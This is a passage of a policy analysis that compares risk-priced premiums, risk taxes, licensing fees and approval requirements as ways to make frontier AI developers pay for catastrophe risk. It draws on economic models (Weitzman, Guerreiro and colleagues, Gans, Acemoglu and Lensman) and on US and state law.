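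The government could avoid this by charging $500 million for each point above 50. The developer would then do the safety work at either score, and the two extra points would add $500 million to its bill, equal to the expected harm they add. A gradual scale also reduces the effect of testing errors. If a test overstated a model's score by one point, the developer would overpay by at most $500 million, while under a sharp threshold the same error could result in a $10 billion bill.

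A charge that rises very steeply has nearly the same problem as a threshold. Sammet and Wale imagine a model so large that the tax on it would be $1 trillion, and suppose someone then finds a way to get the same abilities with half as many parameters. If the tax is proportional to size, it falls to $500 billion, which is still unaffordable. If the tax rises steeply enough near the dangerous size, halving the parameters might cut it by a factor of a million, to $1 million.

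Developers could also stay below a threshold by dividing up the work. With a compute threshold, a company could stop training just short of the limit, then resume and call the result a new model. To prevent this, Sammet and Wale would count all earlier training and treat a model as new only if its training started from random or uniform values.

A threshold based on company size creates a different gap. According to the Carnegie Endowment, most of SB 53's requirements apply only to companies that have trained a model above the compute threshold and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The revenue test spares small companies paperwork, but a risk charge with the same exemption would give a company with $499 million in revenue no reason to guard its model, however dangerous.

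## Is a price better than an approval requirement when the risk is disputed?

A charge lets the developer release any system it is willing to pay for, while an approval requirement leaves that decision to the government. Economists treat this as a choice between controlling a price and controlling a quantity, and Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) examined when the choice matters. If the government knew exactly what safety work costs and how much harm it prevents, it could get the right amount of safety work either by setting a price or by ordering that amount, so the results differ only when the government is unsure.

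Weitzman found no general reason to prefer prices, though he thought most Western economists leaned towards them. His extreme example is an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Offering a price would attract the airlines that can fly most cheaply, but the government couldn't be sure how many planes would come, and too few would mean disaster. It would do better to order airlines to make the flights, even if some found them expensive.

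### When the cost of safety is uncertain

Suppose a developer can do safety work in steps, each costing $10 million more than the one before. The government expects the tenth step to cost $100 million and prevent $100 million of harm, so ten steps would be best. But every step may cost $20 million more or $20 million less than the government expects.

If the government charges $100 million for each step left undone, the developer does eight steps when costs are high and twelve when they are low. If the government requires ten steps, the developer does ten either way. The table shows how much society loses compared with the best choice at the true cost.

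| Harm prevented by each further step | Loss with a price of $100 million a step | Loss with a requirement of ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Always $100 million | $0 | $20 million |
| $40 million less than the step before | $64 million | $4 million |

In the top row, it makes sense to do less when the work is expensive, and the price allows this. In the bottom row, each missing step lets through much more harm than the last, so the government should make sure the developer does about ten. For straight-line curves, Weitzman's formula is

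advantage of a price = v(c − b) ÷ 2c².

Here v is the average squared error in the cost estimate, c is how fast the cost of each step rises, and b is how fast the harm prevented by each step falls. *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing* (Weitzman, 2018) gives the same rule in words: a limit is better when the harm curve is steeper than the cost curve, and a price is better when the harm curve is flatter.

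How steep a catastrophe's harm curve is depends on what the government measures. For a $10 trillion catastrophe, every 0.01 percentage point of probability adds $1 billion of expected harm, whether the risk starts at 0.02% or 0.1%. That curve is flat, which favours a price on probability. If the government can measure only capability, the curve may be steep, because a few extra points might turn a harmless model into a very dangerous one, and this favours a limit.

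A risk-priced premium also has an advantage over the single price in Weitzman's comparison, because it can follow the whole harm curve. In the bottom row of the table, a developer that paid for all the remaining harm would choose almost exactly the right amount of work whatever its costs. Weitzman considered only one price or one quantity because both are simple and familiar, but he acknowledged that theory gives no reason for that limit.

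Weitzman's rule deals with uncertainty about costs. Uncertainty about harm makes a price and a limit less effective by the same amount if it is unrelated to uncertainty about costs, so a dispute about the size of AI risk doesn't favour either one in his model. The dispute can favour one of them if the developer acts on a different estimate of the risk from the government's.

### Testing a system on a limited number of people

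In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) study a developer that is more optimistic than the government. Their model has two periods. In the first, the developer can release its system to everyone or to a limited number of users, which may reveal how harmful it is. In the second, it can expand the release or withdraw the system. As an example, they cite Anthropic, which restricted the release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 to learn about the risks.

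In an invented example of the model, a system has 100 million potential users, and each would pay $100 per period to use it. The government thinks it equally likely that each user causes no harm to other people or $700 of harm, so expected harm is $350 per user. Releasing the system to everyone at once would therefore create an expected loss of $250 per user. A test on 1% of users has a 10% chance of revealing which level of harm is correct, a test on 25% has a 50% chance, and only a full release is certain to reveal it.

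The best test has 1 million users. It costs society $250 million, but it has a 5% chance of showing that the system is safe, in which case a full release in the second period is worth $10 billion. The average gain is therefore $500 million, and the net benefit is $250 million. With 2 million users, the net benefit would fall to about $207 million, because doubling the number of users doesn't double the chance of learning whether the system is safe.

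The general formula in Guerreiro and colleagues' model is

best test size = κ × (αΛN/κ)<sup>1/(1−α)</sup>, up to a maximum of κ.

N is the number of potential users, κ is the number needed to learn the truth for certain, and α measures how quickly the chance of learning rises with test size. Λ is the expected later gain per potential user divided by the loss on each test user, after weighting the two periods by their importance. In the example, κ equals N, α is ½ and Λ is $50 ÷ $250, or 0.2, which gives 1% of N.

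### What each policy does to the test

Now suppose the developer thinks there is only a 10% chance that the system is harmful. The table compares its choice with that of a developer that agrees with the government, assuming that neither bears any of the harm itself and both can pay whatever they owe.

| Policy | Test users if the developer agrees with the government | Test users if the developer is optimistic |
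|---|---|---|
| None | 100 million | 100 million |
| Damages of $700 per user if harm occurs | 1 million | 100 million |
| Advance charge of $350 per user | 1 million | 3.24 million |
| Limit of 1 million users | 1 million | 1 million |

A charge on realised harm works if the developer and the government agree on the risk, because the developer then weighs the same costs and benefits as society. But the optimistic developer expects to pay $70 per user in damages, less than the $100 it earns, so it releases the system to everyone. The government estimates that this loses society $20 billion. Near-miss damages have the same weakness, because they give the least worried developers the least reason to be careful.

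The developer can't ignore an advance charge of $350, whatever it believes. But it thinks a successful test is 90% likely to show that the system is safe, so it expects too much from testing and runs too large a test. This reduces the net benefit from $250 million to $90 million. To correct this, the government would have to add a surcharge based on the difference in beliefs, which would be $400 million for a test of the right size. Developers would then have a reason to pretend to be pessimistic. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore conclude that charges on expected harm reach the best outcome only if the government knows what the developer believes.

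A higher rate doesn't solve the problem for both developers. At $550 per user, the optimist would test on 1 million people, but the developer that agrees with the government would test on only about 310,000. If the government thinks either developer is equally likely, its best single rate is about $479. The average net benefit is then $231 million, only 8% below the best result in this example.

The government can avoid even this loss by limiting the test to 1 million users and deciding on wider release after seeing the results. Both developers want to test on at least that many users, so both choose exactly the limit, and the government doesn't have to know what either believes.

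### How much the kind of tax matters

In the second period of Guerreiro and colleagues' model, either everyone should have the system or no one should, so the best tax is either zero or the developer's whole revenue. A zero tax leads every developer to release the system, and a tax that takes all the revenue leaves no profit from releasing it. The tax therefore works like an approval decision. A charge equal to expected harm would lead to almost the same decision, since the developer would release the system only if users valued it at more than the charge. In a large population, the disadvantage of linear taxes, which charge the same rate for every user, therefore comes almost entirely from the size of the test.

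Guerreiro and colleagues also concede that a discontinuous tax can have the same effect as an approval requirement. The tax is zero if the developer chooses the right number of users, and otherwise at least all of the developer's revenue. In the example, the government could use a less extreme tax of $350 for each of the first million test users and $600 for each one after that. Every developer would then test on exactly 1 million people, whether it agreed with the government or was certain that the system was safe. But the government has to know the right test size to know where to raise the rate, and if it knows that, it could simply set a limit.

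If nobody can withdraw a system after its release, testing it on users cannot inform a later decision. The best policy is then to allow systems whose benefits exceed their expected harm and forbid the rest. A charge that accurately reflects the expected harm and is collected before release has nearly the same effect, even if the developer is optimistic about the risk. Perhaps surprisingly, an approval requirement therefore has its clearest advantage over a price when a mistake can be reversed.

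Limited liability creates another difference between the periods. If the developer can never pay more in a period than it earns in that period, damages fail in both periods, as they do for any judgment-proof firm. An advance charge still works in the second period, because it exceeds the developer's revenue only when expected harm exceeds what users will pay, and then the developer should withdraw the system anyway.

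In the first period, however, a test can be worth running at a loss. The right charge is $350 per test user, but the developer earns only $100 per user, so it pays only $100. Testing therefore costs it nothing overall, and it tests on all 100 million people, even if it agrees with the government about the risk.

This problem arises only if the government lets developers proceed without paying in full. A test on 1 million people would bring in $100 million and incur a $350 million charge. A developer could pay the remaining $250 million from its capital. If it couldn't, the government could block the test, which would protect the public but might stop a small company from running a useful test.

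### Assumptions that favour approval

Guerreiro and colleagues judge every outcome by the government's beliefs, so the optimistic developer is wrong by assumption. If the developer's 10% estimate were right, releasing the system to everyone would gain society $12 billion over the two periods. The limit of 1 million users would gain only $930 million, and the $350 charge would gain about $1.7 billion. The charge gains more than the limit because it lets the developer's confidence affect the size of the test, which is useful if that confidence comes from knowledge.

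The government in the model also knows exactly how much users value the system. Suppose instead that tests put expected harm at $80 per user, and the system is equally likely to be worth $60 or $140 to each user, but only the developer knows which. The government would approve the system, since its average value is $100, and society would gain $20 per user on average. With an $80 charge, the developer would release the system only if it was worth $140, which would raise the average gain to $30 per user. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that prices do well when developers know much more than regulators, disagreement is limited and courts can enforce damages.

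Approval is also easier with only one developer, because the government sets one limit for one test. With five developers of similar systems, it would have to decide whether each needed its own test, and running five tests might expose five times as many people to harm to learn much the same thing.

The model's most important omission for judging a premium is safety effort. The developer can test, release or withdraw its system, but can't make it safer. In practice, approval alone encourages care only up to the standard a system has to meet. A government that approves any project whose benefits exceed its expected harm would approve the earlier $12 billion project without its safety work, so society would gain at least $4 billion less than under a risk-priced premium.

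The model assumes that harm is proportional to the number of users, which favours testing in general because a test on 1% of people does 1% of the harm of a full release. This assumption is plausible for fraud or disinformation. But if the danger is that a system escapes its developer's control, a test with a few users might be nearly as risky as a full release.

### Two models in which charges work

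Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, finds that a tax equal to expected harm leads to the best choices, which seems to contradict Guerreiro and colleagues. In his model, scientists can improve either of two technologies, and people discover whether a technology is harmful by using it. The finding holds given an assumption about how quickly extra scientists produce results. Everyone in the model also starts with the same beliefs about the risk, so the tax doesn't have to work on developers who are more optimistic than others.

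Gans also finds that a tax does at least as well as a ban on use. Suppose a technology does $80 of harm per user and is worth only $60 today, so it shouldn't be in use yet, but more research could raise its value to $120. An $80 tax keeps it off the market until someone improves it, while a ban removes any reason to do the research. But this result assumes that the government would keep the ban even after the improvement. An approval requirement that lets developers apply again would preserve their reason to do the research. If the harm exceeded even the improved technology's value, the case for a ban would be stronger.

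In Gans's comparison, liability for realised harm does at least as well as the tax. However, he assumes that the government can tax only a technology already known to be harmful, whereas liability also deters the use of a technology that might be harmful. A premium on expected harm would apply to both kinds of technology. Liability also covers a larger share of the harm in his model than it would in a catastrophe. He caps it at the value the technology creates, which is at least half the harm in his main case, while the developer with $50 billion could pay only 0.5% of a $10 trillion loss.

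Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, argue for delaying the adoption of a new technology such as generative AI. In their model, an economy can adopt the technology sector by sector. A disaster may reveal that it is harmful, and some sectors will then be unable to stop using it. People become more confident that the technology is safe as time passes without a disaster, regardless of how many sectors have adopted it. It is therefore best to start with the least dangerous sectors and add others gradually.

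In the main illustration, the technology has a 20% chance of leading to a disaster, which would arrive after 20 years on average. Half the sectors using it would be unable to switch back. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the technology raises growth by 0.6 percentage points a year, and almost 60 years if it raises growth by 1.8 points. Faster growth calls for more delay because the damage grows with the technology's capabilities.

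Firms adopt too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. A tax can correct this if it varies between sectors:

tax = μλη(δ − γ)Q ÷ (ρ − g).

Here μ is the probability that the technology is the dangerous kind, λ is the yearly rate at which a disaster would arrive, and η is the chance of being unable to switch back. Social damage is δ, the part that firms bear is γ, Q is the technology's quality, ρ is the discount rate, and g is the technology's growth rate. If a disaster caused yearly damage of four times a sector's output and firms bore half of it, the tax would start at about 71% of the sector's output with the slower growth rate in the illustration.

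A uniform tax may fail because it can't change the order in which sectors adopt the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI disinformation, which might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies. A tax high enough to stop those companies might also stop much safer users. The government can instead bar the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until a set date. Acemoglu and Lensman find that combining this restriction with a uniform tax works better than either alone.

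These conclusions differ mainly because the models make different assumptions about disagreement and learning.

| | Guerreiro and colleagues | Gans | Acemoglu and Lensman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do firms and the government agree about the risk? | No | Yes | Yes |
| How do people learn about it? | From a limited release | From using the technology | From time passing |
| When does a charge on expected harm work? | If the government knows the developer's beliefs | If it also covers technologies with uncertain harm | If it varies between sectors |
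| When does a restriction help? | When the developer would test on too many people | When harm exceeds even an improved technology's value | When the tax can't vary enough |

How people learn about the danger also affects how quickly they should adopt AI. Gans (2024) finds that if people learn by using AI, faster adoption can be better as long as they can still stop. Waiting is more attractive if laboratory research or time alone can reveal the danger. But none of these models includes a developer who can spend money to make a particular system safer, so none measures the main benefit of a risk-priced premium.

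### Approval first, then a premium

A government can use approval to control testing and release, and a premium to reward further care. Weitzman points out that a well-designed combination can't do worse than a price or a limit alone, because each is a special case of the combination.

The government would first decide how many people could take part in a test and charge the developer for the test's risk. After seeing the results, it would approve or refuse a wider release. An approved developer would then pay a premium on all the remaining risk. Meeting the government's standard wouldn't exempt the developer, because a system can be safe enough to release and still have billions of dollars of expected harm.

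The next table applies this to the $12 billion project. The risk starts at 0.1%, and each $1 billion of safety work halves it. The columns show society's gain if the government sets the premium using the catastrophe's correct value of $10 trillion, and if it uses only $1 trillion.

| Policy | Society's gain with the correct value | Society's gain with the low value |
|---|---|---|
| Premium alone | $7.75 billion | $2 billion |
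| Maximum risk of 0.05% alone | $6 billion | $6 billion |
| Maximum risk of 0.05% and a premium | $7.75 billion | $6 billion |

The premium leads the developer to do $3 billion of safety work if it is set using the correct value, but it is too weak to encourage any if it is set using the low value. The limit requires the first $1 billion of work in either case.

The limit gives less protection if the government underestimates the probability. If tests detected only a tenth of the true risk, the system would appear to have a risk of 0.01%. It would pass without any safety work, and the premium would be a tenth of what it should be. The government might then do better to require particular precautions, such as secure storage of the model's weights. Weitzman gives a similar example from open-pit mining, where it is very hard to measure the pollution that seeps into the ground but fairly easy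 to check whether a mine has installed the right equipment.

A legislature could also set the limit on risk and leave the premium to an agency. Weitzman notes that an agency may adjust a price more flexibly than a legislature can change a limit, but may also give in more easily to special interests. If the agency gave in to pressure for a low premium, the limit would still apply.

Too strict a limit would make some developers take precautions that cost more than the harm they prevent. For example, a 0.05% limit would require the earlier $6 billion precaution, which prevents only $5 billion of expected harm. An accurate premium would let the developer skip it. A legislature that doesn't know what precautions cost should therefore set a looser limit than its best guess and let the premium encourage further precautions.

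## How does a premium compare with a risk tax and a licensing fee?

A government could charge a developer $10 billion as a premium for an indemnity or as a tax. A licensing fee could hardly be that large, because such fees usually cover the regulator's spending, and no AI regulator has a budget on that scale. The table compares the three charges for the developer in the earlier examples, which has $50 billion of assets and a 0.1% risk of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe.

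| | Risk-priced premium | Risk tax | Licensing fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| What sets the rate | An official estimate of expected harm | An official estimate of expected harm | The regulator's costs |
| What the payer gets | A promise that the government will pay its liabilities | Nothing in return | Permission to operate |
| Who can change the rate | An agency, when the cover comes up for renewal | Congress, unless it lets an agency update the estimate | The regulator, usually once a year |
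| What the charge rewards | Lowering the estimated risk | Lowering the estimated risk | Taking up less of the regulator's time |
| Amount in the example | $10 billion | $10 billion, or $9.95 billion if it leaves out harm the developer could pay for | A few million dollars |

### What the indemnity changes

A premium and a tax at the same rate give a developer almost the same incentive to reduce the risk of a catastrophe it could never pay for. The $1 billion of safety work lowers either charge from $10 billion to $5 billion. A developer that pays the tax also remains liable up to the value of its assets, but this liability adds only about $20 million to what it gains from the safety work.

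The difference matters more for disasters whose damages the developer could pay from its own funds. The next table shows how much the developer saves by halving a 0.1% risk.

| Size of disaster | Does the charge fall with the risk? | Saving with a premium and full indemnity | Saving with a tax and continued liability | Expected harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 trillion | Yes | $5 billion | $5.02 billion | $5 billion |
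| $10 trillion | No | $0 | $20 million | $5 billion |
| $40 billion | Yes | $20 million | $40 million | $20 million |
| $40 billion | No | $0 | $20 million | $20 million |

If the developer is already fully liable for the $40 billion disaster, adding an accurate tax makes its incentive to take care twice as large as it should be, so it would spend $30 million to prevent $20 million of harm. Taxing only the harm that exceeds the developer's assets avoids this.

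On incentives alone, that tax does at least as well as a premium, and it does better where officials are bad at judging precautions. The case for adding an indemnity therefore has to rest on its other benefits, such as paying victims.

An indemnity is also a contract, so the government could write safety conditions into it and cancel the cover of a developer that broke them. The threat would be weak, though, because losing the cover would cost the developer far less than the safety work. Cover against the $10 trillion catastrophe is worth only $50 million to the developer, and cover against an equally likely $40 billion disaster is worth $40 million, so losing both would cost it $90 million.

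### Collecting a risk tax

Much of the case for a tax is administrative. Faivre and Cen point out that governments already know how to assess, collect and audit taxes, and that tax authorities could check a new return against the records they already hold on many AI companies. Companies already employ accountants, so even a small company might not need extra staff to comply. An AI tax could therefore start sooner than a programme that needed a new agency.

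A tax is also easier to pass in the US Congress. Most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, but a procedure called budget reconciliation lets major tax legislation pass with a simple majority. Faivre and Cen consider this a significant advantage when Congress is otherwise deadlocked.

The procedure suits a crude tax better than a risk-priced one. Any senator can object to a provision whose effect on the budget is merely incidental to its purpose, and keeping that provision then takes 60 votes. A tax on each AI chip would probably survive such an objection, but a power to inspect a developer's security or order tests of its models might not, because the power itself would raise no money. Congress could then pass the tax without creating a way to find out which developers deserved a lower rate.

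Tax officials have a similar limitation, because they can check a developer's revenue, chip purchases or electricity bills, but not whether a thief could copy its models. The quantities that are easiest to audit, such as compute and revenue, tend to be poor guides to risk. A safety agency could instead give each model a risk score, which the tax office would multiply by a rate to calculate the tax.

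Congress introduced a tax like this in 1989, on ozone-depleting chemicals, to comply with the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. It made the rate for each chemical proportional to the damage that chemical can do. Masur and Posner, in *Toward a Pigouvian State* (2015), consider it perhaps the best American example of a Pigouvian tax.

One score per chemical is enough because a pound does the same damage whoever releases it. Fleischer warns in *Curb Your Enthusiasm for Pigovian Taxes* that corrective taxes are easy to design only when each unit of an activity does the same harm. Fleischer therefore expects a carbon tax to work well but thinks most taxes on vices raise money without changing behaviour. An agency would have to score each AI model separately and rescore it whenever its safeguards changed.

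Workers' compensation is closer to a risk-priced premium. American employers pay into the system according to how much it pays their injured workers, so those with more dangerous workplaces pay more. Masur and Posner note that this resembles a Pigouvian tax, although it also charges employers for accidents that workers cause themselves. The system works because injuries, unlike AI catastrophes, are common enough to show which workplaces are dangerous.

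A tax may also be slow to change. Congress left the federal gasoline tax at 18.4 cents a gallon for three decades after 1993, while inflation more than halved its value. An AI tax with a rate fixed in law could become outdated within a year. An agency can revise a premium without a new law, but it may not do so. The fee for the American nuclear indemnity, for example, has stayed the same since 1977. Whether the law requires regular updates matters more than what the charge is called.

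Whether a company can deduct the charge from its taxable income can also change the charge's effect. Suppose a profitable developer pays corporate tax at 21% and can deduct spending on safety but not the risk tax. A $6 billion precaution then costs it $4.74 billion after tax. If the precaution halves the $10 billion risk tax, it saves the developer $5 billion, so the developer buys it. But the precaution prevents only $5 billion of harm, so society loses $1 billion. Making the risk tax deductible too would remove this distortion.

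### Why agencies rarely charge for harm

An agency might be able to set a risk charge without waiting for Congress to choose a rate, but Masur and Posner could not find an American agency that had ever imposed a Pigouvian tax by regulation. They also searched the Congressional Record and found only 20 references to Pigou or his taxes. Only one concerned a bill under consideration, which became the Noise Control Act of 1972. That law let the Environmental Protection Agency issue rules about aircraft noise but not charge for it.

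Masur and Posner think the main reason agencies rarely impose Pigouvian taxes is that they don't believe they have the power. The two argue that existing laws often provide it. Under the Clean Air Act, for example, the Environmental Protection Agency could set a pollution limit at or near zero and then fine every polluter an amount equal to the harm from its emissions. The fine would work as a tax. But every company that paid it would technically be breaking the law, so the company might lose government contracts or face private lawsuits unless the government prevented this.

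That argument was already ambitious in 2015 and is harder to make now. It relied partly on *Chevron*, a Supreme Court decision that told judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Court overruled *Chevron* in 2024. In 2022, in *West Virginia v. EPA*, it had also narrowly interpreted the EPA's power over existing power plants under one of the statutory sections that Masur and Posner discuss. An AI agency would be wise to get Congress's explicit permission before charging for risk.

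Another explanation is political. Companies lobby for rules that require the devices they make, because a tax would give them less certain sales. Existing companies may also prefer rules with high fixed costs, which keep out new competitors, to a tax that grows with the harm each company does. In AI, businesses that test and audit models could lobby for compulsory audits, while nobody would make money selling a premium.

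The word "tax" is also a political disadvantage. Masur and Posner report that the Obama administration rejected a tax on greenhouse gases because of the name and favored a market in emission permits, which opponents then attacked as "cap and tax". Many people on the left object for a different reason, that the government should not let a company pay for permission to endanger lives. Calling the charge a premium might avoid the objection to the name, but opponents could describe the indemnity that comes with it as a "liability shield", the term Bessent used when he promised that the government would not become one for AI companies.

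Officials may also avoid charges because charges are unfamiliar. An agency head who tries one gets the blame if it fails in court, while most of the benefit goes to the public if it works. Masur and Posner suggest that a president could change this by ordering agencies to consider Pigouvian taxes, as presidents since 1981 have ordered them to compare the costs and benefits of their rules.

### What an agency may call a fee

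Calling a risk charge a fee does not remove an agency's need for a new law. In *National Cable Television Association v. United States* (1974), the Supreme Court considered an annual fee of 30 cents per subscriber that the Federal Communications Commission charged cable television companies to recover the cost of regulating them. The commission relied on a general law that lets agencies charge for their services. The Court held that this law let agencies charge a company for the value of a service it received, but not for the cost of benefits to the public. Charging for public benefits would be a tax, and the Court would not assume that Congress had given agencies its power to tax.

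By this standard, most of a catastrophe premium is not a fee. An agency relying on the general fee law could perhaps justify charging the $50 million that the indemnity is worth to the developer. The rest of the $10 billion premium pays for a risk to the public, so the agency would need a law that specifically authorised that charge.

Congress can pass such a law. In *Skinner v. Mid-America Pipeline Co.* (1989), the Supreme Court upheld safety fees that Congress had told the Department of Transportation to collect from pipeline companies. As Masur and Posner explain, the Court decided that Congress faces no stricter limits when it delegates the power to tax than when it delegates other powers. The Court took the same view in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) and upheld charges on telecommunications companies even though Congress had set no numerical limit on them.

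Congress could therefore tell an agency to charge developers for expected harm and leave the calculation to experts, as long as it gave the agency enough guidance. It might specify the value of a life, whether to count harm to foreigners, and whether to use the average or the median of expert estimates. Legislators have good reason to make these choices even if they don't have to, because they can change the charge by a factor of a thousand.

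The Constitution also requires bills for raising revenue to start in the House of Representatives. Courts have exempted laws whose main purpose is something else, and Masur and Posner argue that the exemption covers Pigouvian taxes because these taxes exist to discourage harm. Starting the bill in the House would avoid the question.

### The taxes that politicians have proposed

American politicians proposed several taxes on AI in 2025 and 2026, but the prominent ones are not attempts to price catastrophe risk. Faivre and Cen describe three from members of the Senate:

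| Proposal | Who would pay, or on what | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Bernie Sanders's American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act | Large AI companies, once, in shares | Giving the public a share of AI wealth |
| Mark Kelly's AI Horizon Fund | Technology companies, through contributions | Supporting workers, infrastructure and environmental repairs |
| Elizabeth Warren's AI tax | AI companies, with attention to the energy their data centres use | Making companies bear more of AI's costs |

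Warren's proposed electricity tax is partly corrective, because it would encourage companies to use less electricity. Virginia has approved what seems to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. But under an electricity tax, a developer would save nothing by securing its models against theft, and might owe slightly more if its monitoring systems used extra power. Sanders's one-off tax would take the same shares from a careful company as from an equally valuable careless one.

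Faivre and Cen suggest taxing unusually high profits to deal with the risks of large models, though they accept that this would not put a price on any particular danger. Suppose such a tax took 30% of a developer's profit. The $1 billion of safety work would lower the developer's tax bill by $300 million, so the work would cost it $700 million. The developer would not do the work, because it would still reduce its expected liability by only $25 million. A company that was losing money, as OpenAI is, would owe no tax however dangerous its models were.

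*Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (Arbel, 2025) proposes something closer to a charge for risk, combining rewards and penalties. Companies would get a tax credit for safety research, and customers would get one for buying AI products that had passed a reliability test. Companies whose systems endangered the public would pay surcharges and return tax benefits they had already claimed.

A credit is a poor substitute for a premium. Without a risk charge, the developer gains only $25 million from the $1 billion of safety work, so a credit would have to cover at least 97.5% of the cost. Even then, it would make frontier development more profitable without charging for the remaining danger. The customers' credit might improve ordinary reliability, but it would also increase sales, and buyers have little reason to care about a catastrophe that would mostly hurt other people.

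Combining a credit with an accurate premium can lead to too much spending on safety. A 20% credit would reduce the developer's cost for the $6 billion precaution to $4.8 billion. The developer would buy it to save $5 billion on its premium, and society would lose $1 billion. The same credit makes sense for research that rivals can use. If $6 billion of research halved the risk for ten developers, it would prevent $50 billion of harm. The developer that paid for it would save only $5 billion on its own premium, so it would do the research only with the credit.

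Arbel's penalties are also limited, because a government can take back only the benefits it has given. A company that has claimed $200 million in credits can lose only $200 million this way. Tax officials would also have to distinguish real safety research from work that companies had relabelled to get the credit. Arbel thinks they could build on their experience judging claims for ordinary research credits.

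### Fees that pay for a regulator

Licensing fees already exist in many dangerous industries. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission bills companies by the hour for reviewing applications and inspecting plants, and collects most of the rest of its budget through annual fees. In fiscal year 2025, its hourly rate was about $320 and its annual fee was about $5 million for each operating power reactor.

These fees reward safety only incidentally. A badly run plant may need more inspections, and 1,000 extra hours would cost its owner $320,000. But an owner may also have to pay for the commission's review of a safety improvement, so the hourly fee can discourage improvements.

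American drug companies pay the Food and Drug Administration to review new medicines. In fiscal year 2026, the fee for an application that included clinical data was about $4.7 million. It depended on whether the agency had to review such data, not on how many patients the drug might harm.

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the European Commission divides the cost of supervising very large online platforms and search engines among their providers. The total for 2024 was about €58 million. No provider pays more than 0.05% of its worldwide net income. Under the same cap, an AI company with a $4 billion profit would owe at most $2 million, and one that made a loss would owe nothing. In September 2025 an EU court annulled the fee decisions for Meta and TikTok because the Commission had set out its method of counting users in those decisions instead of in separate rules. Even a small fee may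 therefore be hard to adjust quickly.

New York will soon require large frontier AI developers to share the full cost of administering its *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Legislators added this charge late, and California's law has no equivalent, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) says all three states focus on transparency, safety plans and incident reporting.

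The New York law takes effect on January 1, 2027. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that registration has opened and that companies must register by that date. The law doesn't specify a dollar amount or a formula for dividing the cost of the oversight office. If the office cost $20 million a year and five developers split that equally, each would pay $4 million, or 1/2,500 of the $10 billion premium.

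The law allows this charge to cover only the cost of administration, so the state could not turn it into a risk premium by raising it. A developer that halved its risk would save money only if the office then needed to spend less, and it would share that saving with the other companies.

### Why the amounts differ so much

A cost-recovery fee is limited by how much work the regulator does. At the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's hourly rate, $10 billion would pay for about 31 million hours, or a year's work by more than 15,000 people, which is more time than any regulator could usefully spend on one AI model.

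A licensing fee that covered only the current budget for federal testing of advanced AI models would be far smaller than the premium. Faivre and Cen report that the National Institute of Standards and Technology received at least $55 million for AI research in fiscal year 2026, with up to $10 million for its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models. If five developers split the centre's full $10 million equally, each would owe $2 million. Even if Congress multiplied the centre's budget by 100, each would owe $200 million, a fiftieth of the $10 billion premium.

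However, a licensing fee can also exceed expected harm. Based on the nuclear accident estimates in Hanson's report, the expected harm from one kind of accident at Nine Mile Point's Unit 2 is about $74,000 a year. The annual fee for a reactor is about $5 million, almost 70 times as much. Other kinds of accident would add to the expected harm, but the comparison still shows that the fee doesn't measure it. Expected harm may be so low partly because the regulator has spent decades making operators take precautions. If operators paid only for the remaining risk, the regulator could have too little money to keep that risk low.

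### The licence does the deterring

A licence would influence a developer mainly through the threat of losing permission to operate, since a $4 million fee would hardly matter to it. If a regulator made the $1 billion of safety work a condition of the licence, the developer of the earlier $8 billion project would do the work regardless of the size of the fee, because it would be $7 billion better off than if it gave up the project.

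Nuclear regulation shows how strong this threat can be. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after finding that operators had slept on duty. Its reactors did not restart until 1989. Losing two years of electricity sales costs a plant's owner far more than any inspection fee. Drug regulation is similar because a company must show in trials that a medicine is safe and effective before selling it. The EU can fine a large platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the Digital Services Act. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $3 billion, 1,500 times the $2 million supervision fee above.

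New York's law has much weaker conditions. A large developer may not operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the costs. The statement mostly identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, so a careless developer that files and pays can keep operating.

The law's safety duties are separate. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's analysis, says that large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and normally send the state a quarterly summary of any risk assessments of their internal use of models. They must also report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. If a developer promised the $1 billion of safety work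 in its plan and then skipped it, the maximum fine for a first violation would be 0.1% of the money it saved.

Developers also write these plans themselves and can change them, as long as they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. The duty to report may still improve safety by exposing bad practices to officials and the public, but this depends on how customers, investors and legislators react.

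New York may add stronger conditions. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a proposed second law that would require audits by independent, state-licensed auditors and might limit the computing power that AI companies use. That limit could cost a developer billions of dollars in delayed products, so it would be a much stronger threat than a $3 million fine. State rules may not last, though. DWT warns that federal agencies could challenge both the New York and California laws under a presidential order that tells them to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome.

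## Where should the money go?

If ten developers each owed a $10 billion premium, the government would have $100 billion to spend.

In the textbook account of a Pigouvian tax, deterrence doesn't depend on how the government uses the revenue. The developer in the earlier examples can lower its premium from $10 billion to $5 billion by spending $1 billion on safety work, and it would do so even if the government destroyed the money it collected. But the use of the revenue does matter if the developer gets its payments back, or if the people who estimate the risk benefit from a high premium.

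### When developers get their money back

Trout recommends using some of the fees to help developers pay for the safety research they need. Suppose the government did this by returning 90% of each developer's premium as a grant.

| | Without safety work | With safety work | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premium | $10 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| Grant | $9 billion | $4.5 billion | −$4.5 billion |
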